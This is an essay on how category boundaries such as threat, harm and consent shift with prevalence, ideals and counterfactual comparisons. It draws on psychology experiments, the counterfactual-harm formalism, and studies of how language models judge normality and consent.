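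However, the last dot alone can't explain the whole shift. Devine, Germain and colleagues (2022) note in *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* that a model with a longer memory fitted Levari's later data better than one that adjusted only to the previous case. They also argue that the decision boundary moves, rather than perception, because the effect occurs with written proposals. With colours, perception may change too. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the colour shift in two experiments. When people then rated only how similar colours were, without sorting them, their ratings still changed if 90% of the colours came from one category. Range-frequency theory and a model in which recent trials adjust the threshold both predicted the colour shift, so the two explanations are hard to separate on this evidence.

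### Body size and a failed replication

Devine and colleagues looked for the effect in a judgement that matters outside the laboratory by asking 419 women aged 18 to 28 whether computer-generated female bodies were overweight. For about half of the women, the share of thin bodies rose from 50% to 94%. In that group, "overweight" judgements of a normal-range body, with a body mass index of 23.35, rose from 11% to 25%. In the group with a stable mix, they went from 8% to 9%. The researchers had also predicted that women would become more likely to see themselves as overweight, but on average they did not.

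In 2024 the organisation Clearer Thinking repeated the study with 201 women and found no significant effect. It then discovered a flaw in the original design. The line between "thin" and "overweight" images fell at an index of about 20, so the most ambiguous bodies were in the group that became rare. In the last 200 trials of the original study, the women shown more thin bodies saw the 23.35 body only 80 times in total, so the 25% figure represents 20 answers.

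The two sets of data look more alike than one would expect from a failed replication. In both studies, women who had seen more thin bodies were compared with women who had seen a stable mix. In the final trials, the first group more often called each of the five bodies that earlier raters had placed in a middle range overweight. That comparison ignores any difference between the groups at the start, and the numbers are small. The two studies therefore provide weak evidence for widening in body judgements, rather than evidence against it.

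Albrecht and Spektor also cite a 2024 study by Devine's group as showing that the effect does not occur in men's judgements of body size. According to the study's title, however, a change in the prevalence of muscular bodies biased young men's judgements, while a change in the prevalence of thin bodies did not. Perhaps the effect depends on which features people care about.

### The most accurate threshold moves the other way

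Imagine a classifier that gives each message a score *x* for how menacing it sounds. The scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve with a mean of −1, those of threats follow one with a mean of +1, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A share *p* of all messages are threats. To make the fewest errors, the classifier should call a message a threat whenever that is the more probable explanation of its score:

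*p* · exp(−(*x* − 1)²/2) > (1 − *p*) · exp(−(*x* + 1)²/2).

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*) and by the first exponential, then taking logarithms, turns this into −2*x* < ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the best threshold is

*t* = 0.5 · ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

When half of all messages are threats, *t* is 0. When only 6% are, it is 0.5 · ln(0.94/0.06), or about 1.38. The rare category shrinks. The classifier now catches only 35% of threats, down from 84%, but it wrongly flags under 1% of harmless messages instead of 16%. Its overall accuracy is 95.3%, compared with 84.1% if it had kept the old threshold. (A program that called every message harmless would score 94%.)

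Accuracy may be the wrong goal. If missing a threat is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.5 · ln((1 − *p*)/(*kp*)), where *p* is the share of cases that are threats. With *k* at about 16 and threats at 6% of cases, the best threshold is about 0, the same as when threats are half of all cases and both errors are equally bad.

It makes sense to move the classifier's threshold because its score, like the phrase "you're finished", is incomplete evidence of a threat, and a given score makes a threat less likely when threats are rare. By contrast, a dot's colour settles whether it is blue, as far as anything does. If a judge can see every relevant fact and wants to apply a fixed standard, a change in prevalence is no reason to move the boundary.

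People also narrow a rare category if someone tells them the right answers. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots were blue, with and without feedback after each answer, as the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. The 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. The researchers suggest that people correct for whatever they can track. Without feedback, they may notice they are saying "yes" less often and compensate. With feedback, they learn that more of their mistakes are now false alarms and become stricter.

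Narrowing was the familiar result long before 2018. In simulated baggage screening, people miss far more guns and knives when only 2% of bags contain one than when half do. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of search tasks, found that shifts were larger when prevalence differed more, and that feedback increased them. It did not find that narrowing depended entirely on feedback, so the type of task probably matters too.

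### A small network that narrowed the category

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a neural network would widen a rare category as people do. They used a long short-term memory network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries some information forward. Each input was a number between 0 and 1, and its label depended almost entirely on whether it was above 0.5. They trained the network on 500 inputs from a balanced mix, then on 500 more, 90% of which came from the lower half.

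On a balanced test, the trained network was about equally good at both categories. On an unbalanced one, its recall, the share of a category's true members that it correctly identifies, was 1.00 for the majority category and 0.61 for the minority. It missed about 63 of the 161 minority cases and almost none of the majority cases. Its weights no longer changed during testing, so the shift presumably came from the earlier inputs in its memory, of which it used at most four at a time. Whatever the cause, the network narrowed the rare category, as the threshold formula would predict.

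The network had a single hidden unit, which leaves very little room to represent the range and ranks of earlier cases. Albrecht and Spektor report that larger versions behaved similarly, so size may not be the main problem. The training probably matters more, because the network learned from correct labels with a penalty for every error, which should bias it towards the more common category. Albrecht and Spektor compare it with people who get no feedback, because it got none during testing, but its training consisted almost entirely of feedback. Lyu and colleagues provide a closer human comparison in a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes. People who first did the task with feedback did not widen the rare category after the feedback stopped.

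These results are weak evidence about large language models. A language model learns what "threat" means from human writing, which is full of relative judgements, and it can compare a message with hundreds of others in the same prompt. If an operator has it grade each message in a fresh conversation, earlier messages can't affect its verdict. If the operator pastes in a long series, the earlier messages become part of the input, and the model could widen or narrow the category in response.

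To test whether the boundary moves when threats become rare, researchers could put the same borderline messages near the end of two series, one with many clear threats and one with few. They could compare how those messages are judged there and in fresh conversations, and shuffle each series to separate the effect of the overall mix from the effect of the message just before.

### Concept creep

The experiments lasted a single session, but some categories have widened over decades. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" for the widening of psychology's harm-related concepts, including abuse, bullying, trauma and prejudice. He distinguished widening downwards, to milder cases, from widening outwards, to new kinds of case. Early research on bullying covered repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones at school. Extending the word to adults in offices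 widens it outwards, and dropping the requirement of repetition widens it downwards. This distinction resembles the one Verheyen and colleagues drew between a changed criterion and a lower threshold.

Written definitions are some of the clearest evidence of shifting boundaries because they have dates. In the 1980s, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual described the events behind post-traumatic stress disorder as outside the range of usual human experience. The 1994 edition dropped that condition, but the 2013 edition tightened the definition in other ways, such as by excluding most exposure through television.

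Other evidence is weaker. Levari and colleagues mention that a 1960 dictionary defined aggression as an unprovoked attack or invasion, while people now sometimes apply the concept to making too little eye contact. Some of this difference may come from comparing a general dictionary with the language of a modern academic debate.

Prevalence-induced concept change could be one cause of concept creep. If severe aggression declines, milder aggression may stand out more, and people may fail to notice the decline because they keep finding new instances. But this explanation works only if clear cases became rarer first, and it fits a concept's expansion to milder cases much better than its expansion to new kinds of cases. Societies also argue about their categories and write down the criteria, which the students in the experiments could not do.

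Levari and colleagues take no position on whether the widening is a mistake. Critics worry that under broad concepts, ordinary distress counts as injury and real progress becomes hard to see. Defenders reply that the old boundaries left out serious harms, often because the people who suffered them had little say. Until 1991, for example, English law generally held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. Few people now think widening the legal category of rape was an error, and a shortage of clearer cases does not plausibly explain the change.

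The reason a concept widened can still affect how much weight the change deserves. If a student rejects a proposal only because worse ones have stopped arriving, the student has learned nothing new about it, so the changed judgment is not evidence that the proposal is unethical. Someone else may have a good argument for rejecting it. People can also act on milder cases without widening the concept. For example, a city with fewer assaults can spend more police time on lesser offences without calling them assaults.

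### How annotators' boundaries enter training labels

Harm detectors learn from human labels, so when the annotators' boundary shifts, the detector's can shift too. Suppose half of the messages in the first batches are clearly harmful. Then the platform installs a filter that removes obvious abuse, and the share drops to 6%. If the annotators get no feedback, they may start to flag more borderline messages, as the Harvard students did, but if a supervisor corrects every answer, they may flag fewer.

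Say annotators label a certain kind of insult harmful 30% of the time in the early batches and 60% of the time in the later ones, and three-quarters of the labels come from later batches. Overall, the share of harmful labels is

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 60% = 52.5%.

A detector that follows the majority will treat the insult as harmful, although it would have treated it as harmless if trained only on the early labels. The insult and the written policy haven't changed. If the developers don't record when each label was made, they can't find the cause of the problem.

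Concept creep could produce the same pattern in labels collected ten years apart, but in that case the later labels might be better. Including some old messages in every batch would show whether annotators' standards had shifted in either case, but not which labels to keep. To choose between the labels, developers have to decide what the category should cover.

Developers can also try to prevent the drift by adding enough clear cases to each batch to keep the mix steady, but this requires extra labelling. Putting messages in random order takes less work. Annotators can still drift, but the drift won't affect one topic more than another just because that topic came up later.

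The first few cases may also matter. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, had 27 people sort numbers into five ordered groups, one number at a time. The average number in each group after five or ten trials was usually close to the average after 30. If an annotator settles on a rough boundary just as quickly, an unusual opening batch could affect many later labels. But the participants could see a running average for each group, which may have kept their categories steadier than an annotator's would be.

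## What is built into a value-laden category

Judgments about harm and consent, unlike judgments about a dot's colour, involve ideals and comparisons with alternatives. People's sense of a normal case includes some notion of how things should go, and judging that someone was harmed usually means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the label, partly because they may have different ideals or compare the case with different alternatives.

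### Normal amounts

Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), asked 92 people about 20 everyday quantities. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. If the order had been random, that would have happened in about seven. Some of the results were:

| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
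|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Students who cheat on an exam (%) | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Middle-school students who are bullied (%) | 27.59 | 2.31 | 27.26 |
| Minutes a doctor runs late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

People apparently thought that the average person watches an abnormal amount of television. The pull towards the ideal was strong for lies but almost absent for bullying, the item closest to harm. Each group had only about 30 people, so results for individual items are noisy, and the researchers chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ.

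Ideals also affect typicality, as they did with Barsalou's foods to eat on a diet. Bear and Knobe wrote six short descriptions for each of eight categories, such as dog, hospital and grandmother, and had 542 people rate them. Ratings of averageness explained half the variation in how good an example people thought each description was. Adding ratings of how ideal it was raised this to 87%. The most average grandmother liked baking and loved her grandchildren but was sometimes grumpy and wanted to be alone. People rated a sweeter one, who knitted and told stories, as less average but more prototypical. Part of the effect of ideals may come from the wording, since "a good example of a grandmother" can sound like praise, but the measure also included ratings of how "paradigmatic" and "prototypical" each example was.

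These results are correlations, so Bear and Knobe also ran an experiment with an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar". People saw 100 stagnars of different lengths for a second each, with a grade for how well each one hunted. The researchers picked the best length at random for each person. When people then adjusted a picture to show a normal stagnar, their choices depended on both the average length and the best length. People asked to show an average stagnar did not shift towards the best length (if anything, they shifted slightly away from it), so the first group had not simply misremembered what they saw. The average and best lengths together explained only 15% of the variation in the "normal" lengths.

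A change in people's values can also cause boundary drift, even if the mix of cases stays the same. If people come to believe that parents should never smack their children, smacking may start to seem abnormal before it becomes any rarer, in which case a fall in prevalence could not explain the change.

### True scientists and true traitors

An ideal can shift a person's sense of what is normal, and it may also provide a second test of whether something belongs to a category. In 2013 Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that some concepts have a "dual character", with one criterion based on concrete features and another based on the value those features usually serve. For the concept of a scientist, the concrete features include running experiments and analysing data, and the value they normally serve is the pursuit of knowledge.

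*Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (Phillips and Plunkett, 2023) describes the main experiment, in which people read about George, who runs studies for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. They then rated two statements from 1 to 7: that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one. For concepts like scientist, the average rating for both statements was just above the midpoint. People mostly agreed that a pharmacist who cared only about her pay was a pharmacist, and rejected the claim that she wasn't truly one. For an animal that looked like a zebra but had the DNA of a donkey, they mostly rejected the claim that it was a zebra and agreed that it wasn't truly one.

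Phillips and Plunkett doubt that this pattern reveals a special kind of concept. In their three studies, supposedly ordinary terms sometimes produced it, and supposedly dual-character terms sometimes didn't. Most of the dual-character terms did not show the pattern when the researchers looked at them individually instead of averaging across them. The surrounding conversation could also change the result, even with the original terms and descriptions. They suspect that people are just using words flexibly, as they usually do.

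Anyone collecting labels faces a similar practical problem on either view. A patient who signs a form without reading it has consented in one sense, but someone could still say she did not truly consent. Annotators asked "Did she consent?" and annotators asked "Did she really consent?" might give different answers even if they agree about what happened. If Phillips and Plunkett are right, the problem could affect more categories, because even an apparently plain category could acquire a second criterion in the right context.

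Most of the examples in this literature are positive concepts, like scientist and friend, whereas harm is negative. *True Traitors and False Friends*, a survey of negative concepts such as enemy and traitor, found that they behave much like the positive ones, though not identically. For instance, someone who betrays a confidence without ill will is in a sense not a true traitor. An annotator might similarly hesitate to label a well-meant act as abuse, even though the person affected suffered just as much.

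### The ideal in language models

Language models learn from text that describes both how things are and how they should be, often in the same sentence. In *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) tested whether models mix the two as people do. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of the hours 100 people spent on it, each with a grade from A+ to D−. In one version, the hobby was healthy and longer hours got better grades. In another, shorter hours did. The researchers then asked GPT-4 for the first number of hours that came to mind, 100 times in each version. When they asked for the average instead, its answer was about right.

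They repeated the test with larger numbers, and these were the mean answers:

| Average in the prompt | Answer when more is better | Answer when less is better |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 46 | 31 |
| 145 | 152 | 143 |
| 245 | 261 | 241 |
| 345 | 361 | 344 |
| 445 | 489 | 442 |
| 545 | 549 | 514 |

All twelve answers moved towards the ideal, by anywhere from 1 to 44 hours with no clear pattern, so the experiment is much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Prompts that warned the model against favouring the better-graded numbers did not remove the effect.

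With real concepts, the model had to supply both the average and the ideal itself. The researchers asked GPT-4 about 500 quantities, such as hours of television, in three separate conversations: what the average is, what the ideal is, and what the number is. For 304 of the 444 concepts they could use (68%), the answer to the third question fell on the ideal side of the average, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Across all fourteen models reported, from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families of 2023 and 2024, the share ranged from 54% to 78%. The lowest was the smallest Llama 2 model, which was not clearly above chance. The highest was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 after instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. That model was already at 73% before the tuning, so the shift toward the ideal seems to come largely from ordinary text, with later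 training adding to it.

Some of these numbers may simply reflect a tendency to give low answers. In the 2024 draft, GPT-4 estimated that people eat 2,400 calories a day on average and should ideally eat 2,000. When the researchers told it to give the first number that came to mind, its answers averaged 3.7. They also averaged 3.6 for how often people check their phones in a day and 3.1 for how many minutes late they are. The model was evidently giving small numbers to almost any question, and where the ideal is zero, any number below the average counts as a pull towards the ideal. The 500-concept test used a plainer question, which may have avoided this, but a general tendency to answer low would still inflate its result if most ideals are below the average. Only the glubbing experiment deals with this problem properly, because the researchers made the ideal high in one version and low in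 the other.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can leave a model unable to draw single answers in proportion to probabilities it states correctly. An answer may therefore miss the average for reasons unrelated to values. This can't fully explain Sivaprasad and colleagues' results, because models without instruction tuning showed the pull too, and changing the grades changed the direction of the error.

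The researchers also conclude, in a public summary called *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), that models' ideals often clash with people's. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.02 between how far GPT-4's answers and people's answers were pulled on the same set of everyday concepts. But they calculated it from the odd answers described above, including the 3.7 calories. The ideals look fairly similar. For television, people's ideal was 1.63 hours and GPT-4's was 1.85, and for calories, people's was 1,900 and GPT-4's was 2,000. GPT-4 was stricter, however, giving an ideal of exactly zero for 19 concepts, while people did so for one. People put the ideal share of high-school students who drink under age at about 14%, perhaps because they thought a lower figure unrealistic.

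Sivaprasad and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate examples from Bear and Knobe's eight categories, which include grandmothers, dogs and hospitals. Its ratings of how good an example each was fell on the ideal side of its "average" ratings in 39 of 46 cases. This is weaker support for a blend of average and ideal than it appears. In six of the eight categories, the mean rating for being a good example was higher than the mean ratings for being average and for being ideal, whereas a blend would fall between them. GPT-4 may simply have given higher ratings when asked about good examples.

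If the pull toward the ideal is real, it matters wherever a model has to say what is normal for a patient. In one test, researchers gave a model the role of a doctor and asked how many weeks a patient with four listed symptoms would need to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, the answer fell on the ideal side of the model's own estimate of the average, which usually meant a faster recovery. Suppose the average recovery from an illness takes six weeks, the ideal is four, and the model treats five as normal. A patient who takes six weeks would then look slow despite being average, and a hospital that plans by the model's figure would try to discharge at least half of its patients too early. The tendency to give small numbers could also explain the test result, but patients would be sent home early in either case.

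### Harm as a comparison

If a patient dies after an operation, whether it harmed her depends on whether she would have lived without it. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted account of harm in philosophy, an act harms someone if they would have been better off overall had it not been performed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a quantity that a computer can calculate.

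Let *a* be the action someone took, *x* the circumstances and *y* the actual outcome. The calculation also needs a default action, the one to compare with, and a utility *U*, which measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Let *y′* be an outcome that the default might have led to. In simple cases the harm is

*h* = Σ *P*(*y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max(0, *U*(*y′*) − *U*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over every possible *y′*. The probability is the chance that the default would have led to *y′*, given everything that actually happened. The maximum ensures that only shortfalls count. If the default would have turned out worse, the harm is zero, and the difference counts as a benefit instead.

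Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. With treatment 1, survival is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so both treatments save the same share of patients. If the chance of a cure is the same whether or not a patient would have survived untreated, 100 patients divide up as follows:

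| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |

If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and no treatment is the default, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. The net gain is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default, so one cannot work out the harm from that difference alone.

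A clinical trial would not reveal the harm either, because no patient can be both treated and untreated. The trial gives only the two survival rates, 50% and 80%, which are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100 dying who would otherwise have lived. Narrowing that range requires a causal model, meaning an account of how the treatment works and on whom.

Richens and colleagues make an agent avoid harm by subtracting a penalty, so that it maximises *U* − *λh*, where a higher *λ* means more aversion to harm. Any positive *λ* favours treatment 1. They also applied the method to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With *λ* at 100, the best dose was 17.3 mg, and a reduced dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the average benefit. Any errors in the statistical model would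 affect these figures, particularly errors about how individual patients would have done without the drug.

Being averse to harm is different from being averse to risk. In another example, an assistant manages an investment for Alice and can scale it up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty. It prefers to shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers Alice's expected return.

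### What can go wrong without the comparison

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if another action would have at least as much expected utility and cause less expected harm. Their main theorems concern what happens to an agent with a factual objective when the world changes.

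If an agent maximises the person's own utility, there is always some change in how outcomes depend on actions that would make a strictly harmful action one of its best choices. The theorem requires outcomes to matter enough to the person that, for the default action and at least one other, the best result of either is better than the worst result of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than live untreated would fail this condition. The proof also assumes a single decision and no hidden common causes of actions and outcomes.

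If an action already has the highest expected utility and another does at least as well, the two must be tied. The agent's only mistake is being indifferent between them, as it would be with treatments 1 and 2.

A second theorem covers every other factual objective, under which the harmful action can score strictly higher than the alternatives instead of only tying with them. It assumes that outcomes matter in the same way for the default and two other actions. Suppose a developer notices the problem with treatment 2 and scores a death after it as −0.5 instead of 0. Treatment 1 now scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the agent picks treatment 1, as it should. Then the disease changes and the treatments swap roles. Treatment 1 cures 80% and kills 20%, while treatment 2 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Both survival rates are still 80%, so the scores are still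 0.8 and 0.7. The agent keeps choosing treatment 1, although out of every hundred patients it now kills ten who would have lived untreated. Retraining the agent on new survival data would make no difference, because the survival rates haven't changed.

The cases changed here, in a way that survival records don't include, but the right boundary of harm did not. Killing patients who would have recovered was harmful before the change and still is.

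The theorem guarantees that some damaging change exists, but not how likely one is. It also assumes a fixed objective. A developer who learned of the swap could rewrite the penalty, and a reviewer who asked what would have happened to each patient otherwise would start to score treatment 1 differently. The theorem shows that a fixed score for visible outcomes can't replace asking what would have happened otherwise. It doesn't show that a language model can't avoid harm, since a model with the relevant facts can consider that question too.

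### Disputes about the comparison

The formula does not determine the default. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a drug with a placebo, and a possibly negligent decision with standard clinical practice. These defaults can lead to opposite conclusions about the same act. Treatment 1 harms nobody compared with no treatment. But if the standard treatment saves 90% of patients, at least ten in every hundred who get treatment 1 die when they would have lived on the standard one. To pick the default, someone has to decide what the patient was owed, which is the kind of value judgement the formula seemed to replace.

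The choice of default also determines whether failing to help counts as harm. If the default is to do nothing, a doctor who withholds a cure causes no harm, however many patients die, because she has done what the default prescribes. If the default is to treat, she has harmed every patient who would have recovered. Richens and colleagues note the same ambiguity in Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm, which could refer to harming by omission or to failing to benefit.

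Pre-emption causes a different problem. If a man poisons someone whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot dead a minute later, the shortfall is practically zero, yet hardly anyone would say that the poisoner did no harm. Richens and colleagues point out that philosophers face the same puzzles in saying what caused an event, and argue that a formal causal analysis can resolve them. For complicated cases, they offer a version of the measure that accounts for the path by which an action led to its outcome.

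Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern prefer to define harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In the simplest settings, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, an act is harmful if it leaves someone below that level and acting differently would have left them better off. The doctor who withholds a cure then harms her patients if the default level for people with a curable disease is survival. But a thief who takes a thousand pounds from a billionaire may not harm him, because the billionaire is still far above any ordinary standard of living. The counterfactual account gives the opposite answer in both cases if its default is to do nothing. The simple version of their definition doesn't count the poisoner's act as harmful either, since the victim dies whatever the poisoner does. The full version draws on Halpern's work on actual causation, which deals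 with such backup causes.

Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition sometimes finds harm where there is none, and that it is too hard to compute for anything but small causal models. It could not handle the aripiprazole doses, for instance, because they vary continuously. But they are defending their own proposal, and difficulty of computation is a reason not to build a definition into software, not evidence that it is false. Both definitions also require a value judgement. Richens and colleagues' definition needs a default action and the rival needs a default level, and people who disagree about what patients or billionaires are entitled to will choose different defaults.

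### Unusual in more than one way

An unusual case of consent can still be a very good one. Few patients agree to surgery by blinking, but if a paralysed patient does so, and she understands the operation and nobody is pressing her, her consent is close to ideal. A few labelled examples of similar patients could help a judge recognise it.

Examples help less when a case is common but far from the ideal. Many people accept terms and conditions they haven't read, which is a normal way to consent but a bad one by most people's ideals. More examples won't resolve this disagreement until whoever writes the labelling instructions decides how much consent is required, and for what.

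Other cases lack an agreed comparison. A couple may conceive a child who has an illness that a child conceived a year later would not have had. If they had waited, this child would not have existed, so the formula has no clear value for *U*(*y′*). Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In a more ordinary case, a lonely teenager who spends every evening talking to a chatbot may be worse off than if he had gone out with friends, but better off than if he had sat alone. A harm detector that reads only the conversation can't determine which of these would have happened, and annotators who do know may still disagree about which one to use as the comparison.

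## Consent under deception: people's judgements and models' judgements

In a typical case of consent, a competent adult agrees to a proposal that they understand and are free to refuse. Medical ethicists have studied the conditions for consent for decades, and *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) lists the main ones as the capacity to decide, adequate information and a voluntary choice. Medicine and research use a particularly strict version called informed consent. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) explains that it arose there because most people can't understand an operation or a drug trial without help, so someone has to explain it and the patient has to be able to understand the explanation.

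Many cases fall short of this. People give in to pressure from a boss, a partner or a persuasive AI companion. They sign things unread, agree while drunk, or say nothing while a nurse rolls up their sleeve. Deception is especially useful to study because every other feature of the case can stay typical. The victim is competent, feels free and says yes, perhaps eagerly, but to something that isn't quite as described.

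### A bicycle, a camera and some reward points

On the standard philosophical view, a lie about something that matters to a person's decision defeats her consent. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), found that most of the Americans she surveyed disagree. In one of her stories, Sophia tells her surgeon to fix her bunion only if her insurance will pay, and he falsely says it will. People judged that she had consented to the operation. When the surgeon instead told the truth and operated despite her refusal, they judged that she had not. People also mostly saw no consent when a man got a woman to agree to sex by blackmailing her or by buying her drinks until she could hardly stand.

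People did judge that some lies invalidate consent. Sommers gave each of 152 people one of three stories about a woman who agrees to sex, and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far she had consented and how far the man had raped her.

| What the woman doesn't know | Consent | Rape |
|---|---|---|
| He is her boyfriend's identical twin | 26 | 73 |
| He has HIV | 46 | 34 |
| He is married | 79 | 5 |

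Perhaps the twin's lie is worse because people care more about who their partner is than about whether he is married. Or perhaps it is worse because sex with a different man is a different act, while a lie about being married doesn't change the act. To tell these explanations apart, Sommers needed one lie that changed the act but hardly mattered to the victim, and another that mattered a lot to the victim but didn't change the act.

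In one story, Steve is collecting loyalty points for a free trip to Europe and orders a $50 toy he plans to give to charity. In one version, the salesperson promises him a bicycle but a camera arrives. In the other, the salesperson falsely tells him that the order will earn points. A total of 604 people read one version of this story or of two similar ones and rated their agreement that "there was consent" from 1 to 7. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports average ratings of 3.68 for the lie about the item and 4.72 for the lie about the points. Yet people thought the points mattered more to Steve than the item did (6.31 versus 5.46).

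They judged the case of Brett, who volunteers for a medical demonstration because he wants to help students learn, in the same way. They thought he consented more fully when the lie was about whether the students would learn anything than when it was about whether the professor would examine his abdomen or his ears.

Sommers concluded that most people think a lie defeats consent when it concerns the essence of the act. The essence is hard to define, and it would be circular to identify it by asking which lies defeat consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore tried two language tests that don't mention consent. A test based on when it sounds right to say that someone did one thing "by" doing another predicted people's consent judgements, but a test based on what someone was "basically doing" didn't. The first result gives the explanation some independent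 support, but evidently not every way of identifying the essence will work.

### Legal rules and rival accounts

American courts have long held that consent obtained by fraud is no consent. By the late nineteenth century they treated feeding someone poisoned chocolates as battery, although the victim ate them willingly. But many lies leave consent valid, because the common law distinguishes "fraud in the factum", a lie about the act itself, from "fraud in the inducement", a lie about only a reason for agreeing. Only the first invalidates consent. Sending Steve a camera is roughly fraud in the factum, and lying about his points is fraud in the inducement.

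Popular judgement therefore follows a real legal rule, but scholars deride that rule because nobody has a principled way to separate the act from its surrounding circumstances. The rule has stark results in rape law. McJunkin points out in *Deconstructing Rape by Fraud* that the law rarely treats sex obtained by deception as rape, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that rape law protects sexual autonomy.

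*Not What I Agreed To*, a philosophical paper on sex and deception, offers another account of these cases, in which a deceived person may give valid consent, but to something other than what happened. Someone who agrees to sex with a condom has not agreed to sex without one, so secretly removing it goes beyond the agreement, while a white lie usually doesn't. On this account, Steve validly agreed to buy a bicycle but was not sold one. The account fits Sommers's results well, and it suggests that "Was there consent?" is a poor question for annotators, because it combines whether the agreement was valid with whether it covered what was done.

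*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022), a later paper, analysed how valid 364 people considered the consent given in stories about surgery, sex or a police search. In the surgery story, for example, Marvin agrees to an operation on his ankle. Across the stories, people rated the consent at 5.98 out of 7 on average when the person giving it had thought carefully about the decision, and 6.38 when the person was capable of doing so but didn't. The rating fell to 4.78 only when the person was incapable of weighing up the pros and cons.

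A second study, with 384 people, made the careless decision clearly wrong for Marvin. He agreed on impulse, under peer pressure, out of superstition or without information he could easily have had. The ratings were 6.15 for the careful Marvin, 5.93 for the careless one and 5.21 for the incapable one, with no significant difference between careful and careless. People seem to require that someone be able to decide well, even if they don't do so. This may also help explain why people tolerate deception, since a lie doesn't change the victim's capacities.

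Even the incapable Marvin scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. On average, people thought his consent was worse than other people's but did not deny that he had given it. A hospital that used this average to decide whether he had consented would therefore operate on him. However, one of the three statements behind the rating was only that the doctor had Marvin's "permission", which is perhaps easier to accept.

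### Eight models read Steve's story

Arbel gave Steve's story to eight models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. He told each model to answer as each of 202 invented personas, such as a 61-year-old married homeowner who leans Democrat. Each persona got one of the two lies at random. Each model made each judgement in a fresh session, so it could not compare the versions and guess what the experimenter hoped to find. The eight models made 1,616 judgements in total.

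| Average rating, 1 to 7 | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, lie about the item | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Consent, lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Importance to Steve, lie about the item | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Importance to Steve, lie about the points | 6.31 | 6.41 |

Seven of the eight models rated consent higher when the lie was about the points, as people did. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated both cases almost the same. If each model were equally likely to match people or not, the chance of at least seven matching would be 9 in 256, or 3.5%. But that calculation assumes the models are independent, and they learned from much of the same text.

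The gap in consent ratings between the two lies was 1.04 for people and about 0.35 for the models, which rated consent far lower than people did in both versions. Arbel suggests that safety training may have made the models less likely to affirm consent, though he says his design can't establish this. Their ratings may also reflect the stricter legal rule that fraud defeats consent.

By contrast, the models exaggerated a different human effect. Arbel repeated a study of negligence in which people judged someone for skipping a precaution. People's judgements were 4.98 points harsher on a 21-point scale when 90% of others took the precaution than when 10% did. For the models, the difference was 9.71 points. Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters.

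### The same order, a different line

For a yes-or-no decision, the level of the ratings matters as well as their order. A company might use the ratings to decide whether customers agreed to a sale, counting anything above 4 as consent. By people's average ratings, Steve consented despite the lie about the points, but not despite the lie about the camera. By the models' average ratings, he consented in neither case, even though the models rank the two lies in the same order as people do.

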